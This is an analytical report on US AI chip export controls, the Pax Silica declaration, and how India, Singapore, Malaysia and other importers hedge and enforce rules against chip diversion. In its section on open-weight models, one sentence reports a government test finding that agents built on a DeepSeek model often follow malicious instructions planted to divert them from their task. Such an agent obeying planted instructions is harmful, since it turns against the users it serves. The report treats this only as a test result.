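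The importer's side is just as loosely worded, but it touches on more sensitive decisions. The members seek to build only networks and data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". They also recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their rules on sensitive technology. The declaration does not name China or any other country of concern. A government could sign it and keep its Chinese data centres without breaking a legal duty, although American officials could then quote the declaration in later talks with that government.

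Countries can also sign a separate statement on AI, and 35 had done so by August. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, expresses an intention to "expand access to AI compute" and calls for regulation that favours innovation. Like the declaration, it is non-binding.

### How India joined

India was not at the December launch of Pax Silica, and commentators there worried that it had missed a chance to shape chip supply chains. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said in January that India would be invited. It signed on 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit, less than two weeks after the two governments announced the framework for a trade agreement. Roy (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, described the trade concessions and Pax Silica as parts of one strategic convergence.

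The *United States-India Joint Statement* (India's Ministry of Commerce and Industry, 2026) is more specific about chips than Pax Silica is. In it, the two countries say they "will significantly increase trade" in technology products, including GPUs. India intends to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including technology products, and agrees to end import licensing procedures that hold up American computer and telecoms equipment. Both countries will cooperate on export controls. The statement does not specify how many GPUs the United States will allow India to buy, or guarantee that GPU exports to India will stay free of licence requirements.

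India also signed a bilateral statement on AI alongside the Pax Silica declaration. Asianet Newsable's *US-India champion pro-innovation AI approach, sign key partnership* (2026) reports that the two countries "intend" to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI" and to encourage investment in data centres. The mention of processors goes slightly further than the statement that other countries signed. They also plan to adopt regulation that promotes innovation and investment. If India later wanted strict rules for AI companies, American officials would probably remind it of this plan, though it would be free to go ahead.

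None of the three texts gave India access to chips it could not already buy without a licence. India was therefore seeking protection against future restrictions, and it is hard to judge how much that protection is worth until someone proposes a restriction.

### The arguments in India

Supporters of joining Pax Silica first cite access to chips. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, sees the declaration as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, which had put India in the middle tier. Bhandari notes that compute is still the main bottleneck for Indian AI developers and that the chips they use come from Nvidia and Google. The argument is sound, but it depends on American officials treating a statement of intent as a reason not to restrict chip exports to India.

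Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, emphasised jobs and investment. At the signing, he said that the world's chip industry would need nearly a million more skilled workers, according to *India Joins Pax Silica Initiative to Strengthen Trusted Semiconductor and AI Ecosystem* (2026) in the Indian government magazine Informatics. The heads of Micron and Tata Electronics took part in a discussion afterwards. Both companies had committed to their Indian plants before Pax Silica existed, so the plants are poor evidence of what membership can attract. New projects from companies that had not invested in India before would be better evidence.

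Membership may also give India more say. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) thought it would let India help shape the global AI order, and India would find it harder to influence the group from outside. But that influence may be limited, because the group grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months and the United States still writes the export rules alone.

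The main objection is that India could lose some of its freedom to choose its partners. Successive Indian governments have avoided formal alliances, and Indian companies often buy Chinese equipment because it is cheap. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against too much dependence on the United States. If India does exclude Chinese suppliers from AI, Bhandari thinks it will be for its own reasons, as when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks. On this view, India can accept most of the declaration without changing its policy, as long as Washington does not ask for more.

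Russia is a harder problem for India. It supplied 36% of India's arms imports between 2020 and 2024, more than any other country, and became one of its largest oil suppliers after the invasion of Ukraine. Pax Silica does not define "country of concern", so the Indian government cannot be sure that the term will always mean only China. The United States has already used trade to pressure India over Russia. In August 2025, it added a 25% tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil, which raised the total tariff to 50% for many products.

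That tariff also illustrates the complaint that American promises do not last. In January 2025 the Biden administration planned to cap India's chip imports. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May, raised tariffs on India in August, and agreed to cut them to 18% the following February. The Supreme Court then ruled against the legal basis for the 18% tariff on the same day that India signed Pax Silica. The trade framework lets either country modify its commitments if the other changes the agreed tariffs, but it does not protect Indian buyers if BIS changes the chip rules and leaves tariffs as they are.

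India was probably right to sign. It had to give up very little, and staying out would have made it easier for American officials to treat it as an outsider. But the objections about Russia and American reversals will be stronger if the next document turns these intentions into obligations.

### Singapore signed and still needs licences

Singapore joined Pax Silica at the start and had a good record with Washington, but neither spared it from new US chip export controls. ITIF and NE Global disagree about which other countries signed in December 2025, but both include Singapore. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reports that BIS imposed licence requirements on chip exports to Singapore and four other countries in November 2026. India, which joined Pax Silica two months after Singapore, is not among the five.

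Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to American officials and affected companies (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, was in San Francisco the next day and asked for "trusted access" for companies with legitimate uses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). The Pax Silica declaration had offered something very close to that eleven months earlier.

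BIS gave diversion as its reason for choosing the five countries, and there is evidence for this in Singapore. Teo said the authorities were still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). An investigation does not prove that Megaspeed broke any law. Companies also buy chips in Singapore for use elsewhere. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its sales were shipped there. Most of this trade is legal, but it makes chips harder to trace to their final users.

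Diversion alone does not clearly distinguish Singapore from India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had exported more than 1,000 high-end Dell servers, some containing controlled AI chips, to Russia. BIS could have used this case against India if it had been looking only for evidence of diversion. It may have judged one reported case less serious than the larger trade through South-East Asia, or it may have cared more about diversion to China than to Russia.

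A second possibility is that BIS was mainly concerned with Chinese customers who rent chips. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the rule as aimed at China's remote access to chips through data centres in South-East Asia. This would explain why Brazil is on the list, since ByteDance has been planning a very large data centre there. It would also help explain India's absence. In April 2020 India tightened its rules on investment from neighbouring countries, including China, and that June it banned TikTok after a deadly border clash, so Chinese companies have had less reason to set up there. If this reading is right, India's dispute with China helped its access to chips more than signing an American declaration did.

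Trade talks and Nvidia's sales may have mattered too. The United States was negotiating a trade deal with India and had said it wanted to sell India more GPUs, so a new licence requirement would have undercut its negotiators. Singapore had less to bargain with, because it has charged no tariffs on American goods since a free trade agreement took effect in 2004. Restricting India would also have hurt Nvidia more directly than restricting Singapore or Malaysia. Much of India's planned demand comes from Indian companies such as Reliance, while in Singapore and Malaysia the exemption for US-headquartered companies protects sales to the large American cloud providers.

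The presence of Chinese customers seems to be the best single explanation because it fits both the choice of all five countries and India's absence. This explanation overlaps with diversion, since a data centre built for Chinese customers is an obvious place to hide chips bought on their behalf. The evidence is still thin, and BIS has not published a score for each country. Later decisions should help distinguish between the possible explanations. If Singapore gets relief after dealing with Megaspeed and similar cases, that would point to diversion. If it gets relief after promising investment in the United States, its enforcement record was probably less important. If India rents its spare public GPUs to Chinese companies and BIS then adds the country to the list, Chinese customers will look like the real reason.

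### What India could ask for

The UAE got specific terms because BIS wrote them into a regulation with named recipients. India does not need such a list while its imports require no licences, and asking for one might suggest that it would accept a restriction. It would gain more from an agreement on what happens before a restriction begins. Washington could promise, for example, to consult Delhi before adding India to the November rule, to let companies complete orders they had already placed, and to allow repairs and software updates for chips already in India. Bhandari similarly argues that the United States should assure buyers that it will not withdraw its technology arbitrarily.

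Reliance's planned site shows why such a promise would matter. If BIS added India to the list halfway through delivery of 450,000 GPUs, the company could be left with 225,000 and a half-empty data centre. A guarantee for existing orders would let it finish the site, although it would still need licences for the next generation of chips. India has the best chance of getting these terms in the final trade agreement, because Washington also wants something from India in that deal.

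## Hedging between the United States and China

India would still rely on Washington to keep any promise about existing orders. A government can reduce that reliance by hedging. For AI, the five common ways are to buy chips from several vendors, admit Chinese cloud companies and investors, run open-weight models (which anyone can download and use), share compute with other middle powers, or keep commitments to the United States and China vague.

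How much each hedge helps depends on how a country loses access. BIS could stop approving chip shipments to the country, Nvidia could choose to stop shipping while other American vendors continued, or American companies could close the country's accounts for cloud services and AI models.

| Hedge | BIS stops new chips | Nvidia alone stops shipping | US companies close accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
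| Several US chip vendors | No help | Helps | Helps if local companies own the chips |
| Chinese chips and cloud companies | Small help | Small help | Helps |
| Open-weight models | Help on chips already installed | Help on chips already installed | Help |
| Compute shared with other countries | Helps if a partner can still buy | Helps if a partner can still buy | Helps if no US company runs it |
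| Vague commitments | No direct help | No direct help | No direct help |

### What the hedges cost

A second American vendor can be useful when the first stops shipping, as South-East Asian buyers learned in November 2026. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia suspended shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro told customers there that Nvidia was not releasing their orders. A buyer waiting for AMD servers might still have needed a US licence, but not Nvidia's consent. However, using both vendors would have meant paying engineers to adapt and test its software on two kinds of chip.

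Chinese cloud companies and investors bring money and customers. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia approved data centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, or 35% of all the investment it approved. American investors accounted for about RM60 billion of investment in the country and Chinese investors for RM38 billion, so Malaysia would lose a lot by turning either away.

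But much of the Chinese business depends on American chips. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas cited a 2025 forecast that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, about 18% of the country's projected capacity. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of South-East Asian capacity at 32% to 63%, which is too wide a range to help lenders much. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never materialise, because operators had reserved electricity for Chinese clients.

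Sharing compute lets small countries use a bigger machine than they could afford alone. European governments do this through EuroHPC, a joint programme that buys supercomputers for researchers. Its largest machine, Jupiter in Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so the members still depend on the United States.

Sharing could also help the five countries that BIS named in November. The remote access rule is aimed at Chinese customers, so a Malaysian-owned company that could not get a licence to import GPUs could rent them in Hyderabad. India already plans to offer its spare public GPUs to foreign customers. The Malaysian company would then depend on India as well as the United States, and an Indian operator short of capacity would probably serve Indian customers first.

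Vague commitments are easy to make and let a government wait to see what each side offers. They also make it hard for lenders and chip sellers to predict what the government will allow next year, so some will charge more for the risk or go to another country.

### Malaysia: accepting US conditions for US companies

Malaysia learned early how Washington would react to Chinese chips. On 19 May 2025, its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026, along with models from DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the announcement as evidence that China was already exporting a complete set of AI technology. Within about a day, Teo's office withdrew the remarks, and the trade ministry said the system was a private project that the government had neither developed nor endorsed. Huawei said it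 had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

The government was more careful when BIS released its new rule in November 2026. AsiaOne, a news site, reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply. The same day, he said Malaysia was asking American officials to explain the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The ministry would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. Waiting for that notice gave officials time to work out a position, but the rule has applied to sellers and operators since 19 November, whether or not Malaysia notifies anyone.

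Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim meanwhile reassured China that Malaysia would keep working with Chinese companies, in an interview published on 24 November and quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026). He denied tilting towards Beijing, though he found it generally easier to deal with. He considered it "fair" for Washington to forbid an American company to export to China, and said Malaysia would observe such a condition. Also on 24 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, and Malaysia's trade ministry responded by having its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve them.

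Anwar set out the position more fully in parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. It would not bar companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar had already told President Trump this in Manila, and said of the American condition that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its chip and electronics industries.

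The condition Anwar described differs from the November BIS rule, which restricts advanced chips going into Malaysian data centres and the compute those data centres provide to Chinese companies. The rule does not require chips made in Malaysia to go to the United States or forbid Chinese factories in Malaysia. Anwar may have been describing a demand from the trade talks. His refusal left Malaysia free to comply with the BIS rule.

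When a Chinese company in Johor wants to use American chips, Anwar treats any conditions on the company as a matter between it and the government that imposed them. On this view, Malaysia can let BIS restrict the chips and still welcome the Chinese investor. Malaysia also avoids saying whether it shares Washington's security concerns about China, which matters because its trade agreement with the United States calls for it to match US restrictions when the two countries share a concern. But some Chinese-backed data centres make little commercial sense without Nvidia's chips, so Malaysia may still not get the investment.

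On 1 December, *US chip curbs* (Ariffin, 2026) reported that Malaysia was seeking further clarification before implementing controls. Five days later, Anwar told the trade minister and the second finance minister to ask chip manufacturers about the effects, saying that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. A Straits Times article, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), adds that Anwar had discussed the rule with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president. He argued that a common position among the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional group, would strengthen their case.

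### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

A common position would have to accommodate some large differences. Singapore has been the most willing to help Washington. On 24 November Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get round US controls, and offered to facilitate American checks on how they used their chips. But he also said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

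A week later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", but he offered no exemption. Singapore can still attract American companies, which are exempt from the new licence requirement. Ng notes that OpenAI opened a laboratory there in May and that Anthropic opened an office.

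Indonesia took a similar line but said less about enforcement. On 27 November its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced that the government would agree a single position internally, strengthen oversight of data centres and talk to Washington about licences. Antara News reports that Hafid urged operators to know who their customers are and what they are computing. Knowing what customers are computing is useful because BIS exempts recommender systems, and Hafid said most of the AI services that Indonesians use fall outside the rule. On 1 December Helberg said the United States looked forward to working with Indonesia on secure exports (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026).

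Thailand mostly tried to calm investors. Its Commerce Ministry stressed that the rule required licences and was not a ban, and sought talks on the criteria and exemptions. The ministry also said that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, the newspaper Bangkokbiznews reported. That figure understates Thailand's exposure, because US rules also cover Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Finance Ministry expected chips to take somewhat longer to arrive but saw no need to panic, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). It thought the rule might also help put Thailand's data centre industry in order.

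Brazil had said the least. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that, the day after BIS released the rule, President Lula's government was assessing its impact. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, identifies risks to the federal government's plan to buy a supercomputer and to private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through an incentive scheme called Redata. A licence for a government supercomputer should be easier to justify than one for a data centre whose main customer is Chinese.

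None of these governments responded by threatening to buy Chinese chips. Their tones differed, but this did not lead to different treatment at first. Nvidia's reported halt covered both Singapore, which was cooperative, and Malaysia, whose prime minister was publicly defending ties with China.

### Chinese AI chips as a second supply

The governments had good reason not to make that threat. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. Its 910C chip contains two dies and has a TPP of about 12,500, or 6,250 per die. If all the dies were of that kind, the year's output would equal:

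1,600,000 × 6,250 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 630,000 H100s

That is less than 60% of what Reliance plans to install at Jamnagar alone. Chinese companies would also have priority for most of the chips. Smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon add less to the supply than one might expect from their number, because they compete with Huawei for scarce advanced wafers and memory.

Exports are harder to measure than production. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older 910B chips, in the low thousands, to possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but that no deal was final. Huawei may be able to offer more in late 2026, but to supply a buyer that needs tens of thousands of chips, it would have to put that buyer ahead of Chinese customers.

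The older chips are also weak. Harithas cites the 910B's speed as 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. For 16-bit operations, this gives a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400, or 28% to 41% of an H100's. If Malaysia's 3,000 Ascend units had been single 910Bs, the national system would have matched only about 850 to 1,200 H100s. Huawei's newer 950DT has about half an H100's TPP and is a better option, mainly for running models.

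Software also makes it harder to switch from Nvidia to Huawei. Developers need Huawei's CANN software to get good performance from Ascend chips, much as they use CUDA with Nvidia's. Huawei began releasing CANN's code publicly in 2025, so outside programmers can help improve it. Huawei researchers trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips that year. But the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, went back to Nvidia for training after repeated technical problems, and kept the Ascend chips for running the model. A ministry in Jakarta or Brasília would have far fewer engineers to solve such problems.

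#### The legal risk of using Ascend chips

Buying Chinese chips can also endanger a country's supply of American ones. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips, naming Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It said that companies had probably used US technology to design or make such chips without the required US licence. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, selling, financing, servicing or using a product covered by US export rules if they know it was made or supplied in violation of those rules.

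When BIS announced the guidance, it said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them, but the legal reasoning stayed the same. A Malaysian data centre that installed 910Bs could face fines, criminal charges or the loss of access to US goods. The 950DT came after the guidance, but its TPP is above the 4,800 threshold, so the same reasoning could apply to it.

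China responded by warning that anyone who carried out or helped with the US measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore be penalized in the United States for using Ascend chips and in China for publicly refusing them to comply with the US measure. Its safest course is to avoid buying the chips and give a commercial reason, such as price or software.

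Malaysia's withdrawn announcement came six days after the BIS guidance. This fits Farrell and Newman's prediction that importers will hold back from buying Chinese chips as long as doing so puts their American supply at risk. Hirschman would have expected more interest in a second supplier, but Chinese chips may still be too scarce and too weak to test his argument properly. Kuik's account better explains how Malaysia acted in public. It defended its right to work with China while avoiding a purchase that would force it to choose between China and the United States.

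### Open-weight models

Models are easier than chips to obtain from a second supplier. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and are some months behind the strongest closed American models. A country can download one without hosting a Chinese company, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

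This saves the cost of training a model, but the country still needs chips to run one. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Running the full model therefore takes at least two such servers, even for a few users.

A popular service needs many more chips. By DeepSeek's own figures, it used an average of about 1,800 H800s on one day in February 2025 to run V3 and the related model R1 for the public. It had trained V3 on 2,048 of the same chips in less than two months. A country that adopts V3 avoids those two months of training, but it may need almost as many chips for as long as people use the service.

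Open models also carry risks. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, but governments can repeat such tests themselves. Chinese models may also avoid or slant political topics, and further training can only partly reduce this.

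A country's access to new models is less secure than its access to the copies it already has. A developer can stop publishing its weights, as some have done with their best models. Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips that they rent in places such as Malaysia. If the November rule cuts off that compute, countries that depend on Chinese open models may have to wait longer for better ones.

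### Have importers drifted away from US technology?

Harithas predicted in February 2025 that US controls would eventually push importers away. Other countries had little reason to worry while the controls covered mainly China, but the AI Diffusion Rule aimed to keep countries such as India and Malaysia behind the leading AI developers. Harithas expected their governments to comply in public while looking for alternatives. A group of them could develop a "Third Way" instead of turning to China, with shared compute, open models and simpler chips for particular tasks.

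The counterargument is that importers have no alternative supplier to turn to. A country may be able to design a chip for a narrow industrial task, but the designer still needs a foundry, memory and software, and US rules cover much of that supply chain. Harithas accepted that China could not replace Nvidia in the short term and that RISC-V chips were no immediate solution. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long American dominance will last, and whether importers need the best chips or only adequate ones.

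Harithas named three conditions for the controls to hold: complying has to be less burdensome than switching, alternative technology has to remain too inefficient, and China has to progress more slowly than Washington expects. The first still holds for most buyers, though BIS made complying more burdensome for five countries in November. The second holds for training large models but less clearly for running them, since a slower chip can be good enough for a translation service. The third is the most uncertain. Huawei is still years behind Nvidia, but not every buyer needs chips as good as Nvidia's best.

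So far, importers have not moved away from American chips. Harithas thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the Diffusion Rule, but the administration stopped enforcing it within months, which removed much of the pressure to switch. G42 and Humain then tied themselves more closely to American suppliers, and India and Singapore joined Pax Silica. Harithas could reply that governments are complying in public while preparing to leave, but such governments would at least be paying for alternatives. The clearest example among the eight is India's planned GPU, which is still at an early stage.

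Middle powers have hedged more with models than with chips. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. G42 had given up Chinese hardware to get American chips, but it could still use Chinese model weights. In November AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model that also used Qwen, after basing earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Harithas was right that open models would give importers some freedom, but importers have run these models mostly on American chips.

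The November rule is a better test of the argument than the Diffusion Rule was, because BIS is enforcing it. If Malaysian companies wait months for licences and Chinese vendors can offer tens of thousands of usable chips, some will be tempted to switch. A surge in the use of Chinese models would be weaker evidence than a switch to Chinese chips, since a company can download a model for free and keep buying from Nvidia.

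### How India hedges

India hedges much less between the United States and China than Malaysia does. It buys American chips and has kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks, banned many Chinese apps and made Chinese investment harder. Its public GPU programme includes chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon as well as Nvidia. That gives India some protection if one company runs short, but not if BIS restricts exports, because all four companies are American.

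India's diplomacy is less one-sided. In August 2025, the month the United States raised its tariffs on India, Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his first visit to China in seven years. Better relations with China could bring India investment and industrial parts. They could also weaken its advantage with BIS if Chinese companies became large users of Indian data centres.

India has been more open to Chinese models than to Chinese companies. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data in the country. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The two decisions are compatible because a model on an Indian server does not have to send data to its developer. Indian companies also use open models from elsewhere. Sarvam AI, for example, based a 2025 model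 on one from the French company Mistral.

India's government could keep copies of several strong open models, adapt them to Indian languages, and regularly test whether essential services work on them. India has 38,000 public GPUs, about 20 times as many as DeepSeek used for its public service on one day in February 2025, and many are idle. If American companies closed Indian customers' accounts, India could keep translation, benefits and health services running on these GPUs for several years. Indian companies that wanted to train competitive models would still need new American chips.

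## Enforcing US chip rules on one's own territory

Whether a government aligns with Washington or hedges, its access to American chips can depend on what companies do with them inside its borders. BIS named Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026 because it saw a risk of diversion there, but neither country's courts apply US export rules. A Malaysian judge can punish a company only for breaking Malaysian law, which does not include the terms of a US licence. BIS can fine the company or cut off its supply, but it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, so it relies heavily on local customs officers and police to find out what happened.

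### What a host government has to be able to do

For US rules to work in Malaysia, someone there has to know who imports AI chips, check that the chips are still in place, see who rents them, and prosecute people who lie about any of this. Malaysian law helps with each task, but not enough:

| Task | What Malaysian law provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Know who imports chips | Customs declarations | A separate entry for AI servers, which share customs codes with ordinary computers |
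| Check that chips are in place | Powers to investigate suspected offences | An inventory to check against |
| See who rents chips | Conditions on investment approvals | Proper records of data centres' customers |
| Prosecute false declarations | Customs, fraud and export offences | Evidence, which is often abroad |

Inspections are easier than they sound, because an inspector does not have to count every server. Suppose 10% of the servers in a data centre have disappeared and the inspector looks for 30 machines picked at random from the inventory. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

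1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

To be equally sure of catching a 1% loss, the inspector would have to look for about 300 machines. The method fails if the operator knows in advance which ones the inspector will ask for, or if nobody has a reliable list of serial numbers.

Renting chips is harder to detect because customs has nothing to inspect when a company in Shenzhen logs in to a server in Johor. The server's operator knows who pays the bill, though not always who owns the customer. Malaysia could make operators report their large customers, for example as a condition of tax incentives, and then compare the totals with the US remote access threshold.

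### Malaysia: a permit to leave, but no record of arrival

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. Companies have to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry issued the rule under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, so Malaysian courts can enforce it. Before then, a shipment could break US rules without clearly breaking Malaysian ones.

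The permit applies to chips leaving Malaysia. A company that imports 1,000 GPUs and installs them in Johor does not need one, so the ministry may learn about those chips only when someone applies to export them, which smugglers will not do.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained about this gap in parliament on 1 December 2026. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Malaysia had proposed that the United States provide a list of the importing firms.

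Washington may not have a complete list of Malaysian buyers. Most of them needed no US licence until 19 November 2026, so BIS received no applications from them. US law also keeps licence information confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Nvidia should know more about the buyers. In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, Geraghty (2026) argues that US law already required the company to know who they were. Supporters of its chief executive dispute this. But Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and distributors, and the seller's records become less reliable each time a server changes hands.

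The November rule will produce better records, since sellers must now either apply for a licence or report shipments to US-headquartered companies. Washington could share these records with Malaysia. For chips that arrived earlier, Malaysia would do better to ask the data centres. Only 117 projects have been approved, some still under construction, and the ministry could require each operator to declare its chips by model, serial number and site. It could also ask for the same details on the import declaration for new arrivals, and neither step needs Washington's permission.

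#### The Megaspeed investigations

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most prominent test of these powers. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products in two years. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible export control violations. US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

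On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether any chips imported by SpeedMatrix, a local subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed, had been re-exported. The ministry was responding to allegations that SpeedMatrix may have been used to get restricted chips to China, and stressed that it had never cleared either company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026).

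Malaysian police had been investigating wider US allegations of diversion since April 2025, including whether smugglers used the country as a transit point and whether local companies acted as fronts (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). The trade ministry leads the investigation, with help from customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator. Including the central bank and tax authority makes sense because bank transfers and tax returns can reveal a front company that looks normal on a customs form. But after 19 months, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, called the investigation very complex and declined to say whether it had found evidence to support the allegations (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026).

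On 19 November the Malaysian government widened its inquiries. It will review whether chips brought into or through the country left again, and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Without a record of what arrived, the reviewers will have to reconstruct one from invoices, shipping documents and the sellers' files.

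The case also shows the limits of site visits. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had visited several Megaspeed sites and seen an ordinary small cloud business. A visitor can confirm that the servers in a room are real, but needs the full purchase history to know whether others are missing. Megaspeed has since announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* in Tom's Hardware. The audit will be much more convincing if someone outside the company compares the GPUs' serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records.

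### Singapore: prosecuting the lie

Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. It does enforce multilateral controls through its strategic goods law.

Singapore has prosecuted people over AI servers. In February 2025 police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three men, two Singaporeans and a Chinese national, with fraud. Prosecutors accused them of deceiving server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and went on to Malaysia. The transactions were worth about $390 million.

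The prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone broke a US rule, since US rules are not part of Singaporean law. Because of US controls, suppliers ask buyers who will use the servers and where. If a buyer lies to get the goods, that can be fraud in Singapore regardless of why the supplier asked, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

This approach works only if the supplier asked the right question and kept a record of the answer. It cannot be used against a data centre that truthfully tells its supplier it will rent chips to Chinese companies. A prosecutor may also need witnesses or documents from the country where the servers went, which in this case means Malaysia first.

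Malaysia's July 2025 rule explicitly covers US-origin AI chips, which Singapore's law does not, but Singapore has done more to bring cases to court. Malaysia could bring similar cases without passing a new law, since cheating a supplier out of goods and making false customs declarations are already crimes there. Singapore's neighbours may find this politically easier than enforcing US controls directly, because a minister can defend a fraud case as protecting honest business without taking a position on China.

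### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips are smuggled, and estimates vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, more than three times India's public stock of GPUs. The range is so wide because they relied largely on press reports of individual deals and had to make assumptions about how much the reporters had missed.

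The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 offers a partial check. A server with eight H100s costs roughly $250,000 to $400,000, so if the whole gap were such servers, it would amount to:

$3,200,000,000 ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 64,000 chips

$3,200,000,000 ÷ $250,000 × 8 ≈ 102,000 chips

This figure could be too high or too low. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones. Customs agencies also record trade differently. If a Malaysian-made server goes to China through Hong Kong, China may list it as coming from Malaysia while Malaysia lists it as going to Hong Kong. On the other hand, the figure covers only one country and leaves out anything that Chinese customs did not record as a server from Malaysia.

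Court cases give a much lower figure because they include only what investigators have found. At the same prices, the $390 million in the Singapore case would have bought roughly 8,000 to 12,000 chips. Tom's Hardware also reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 chips at eight per server. The two cases may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice.

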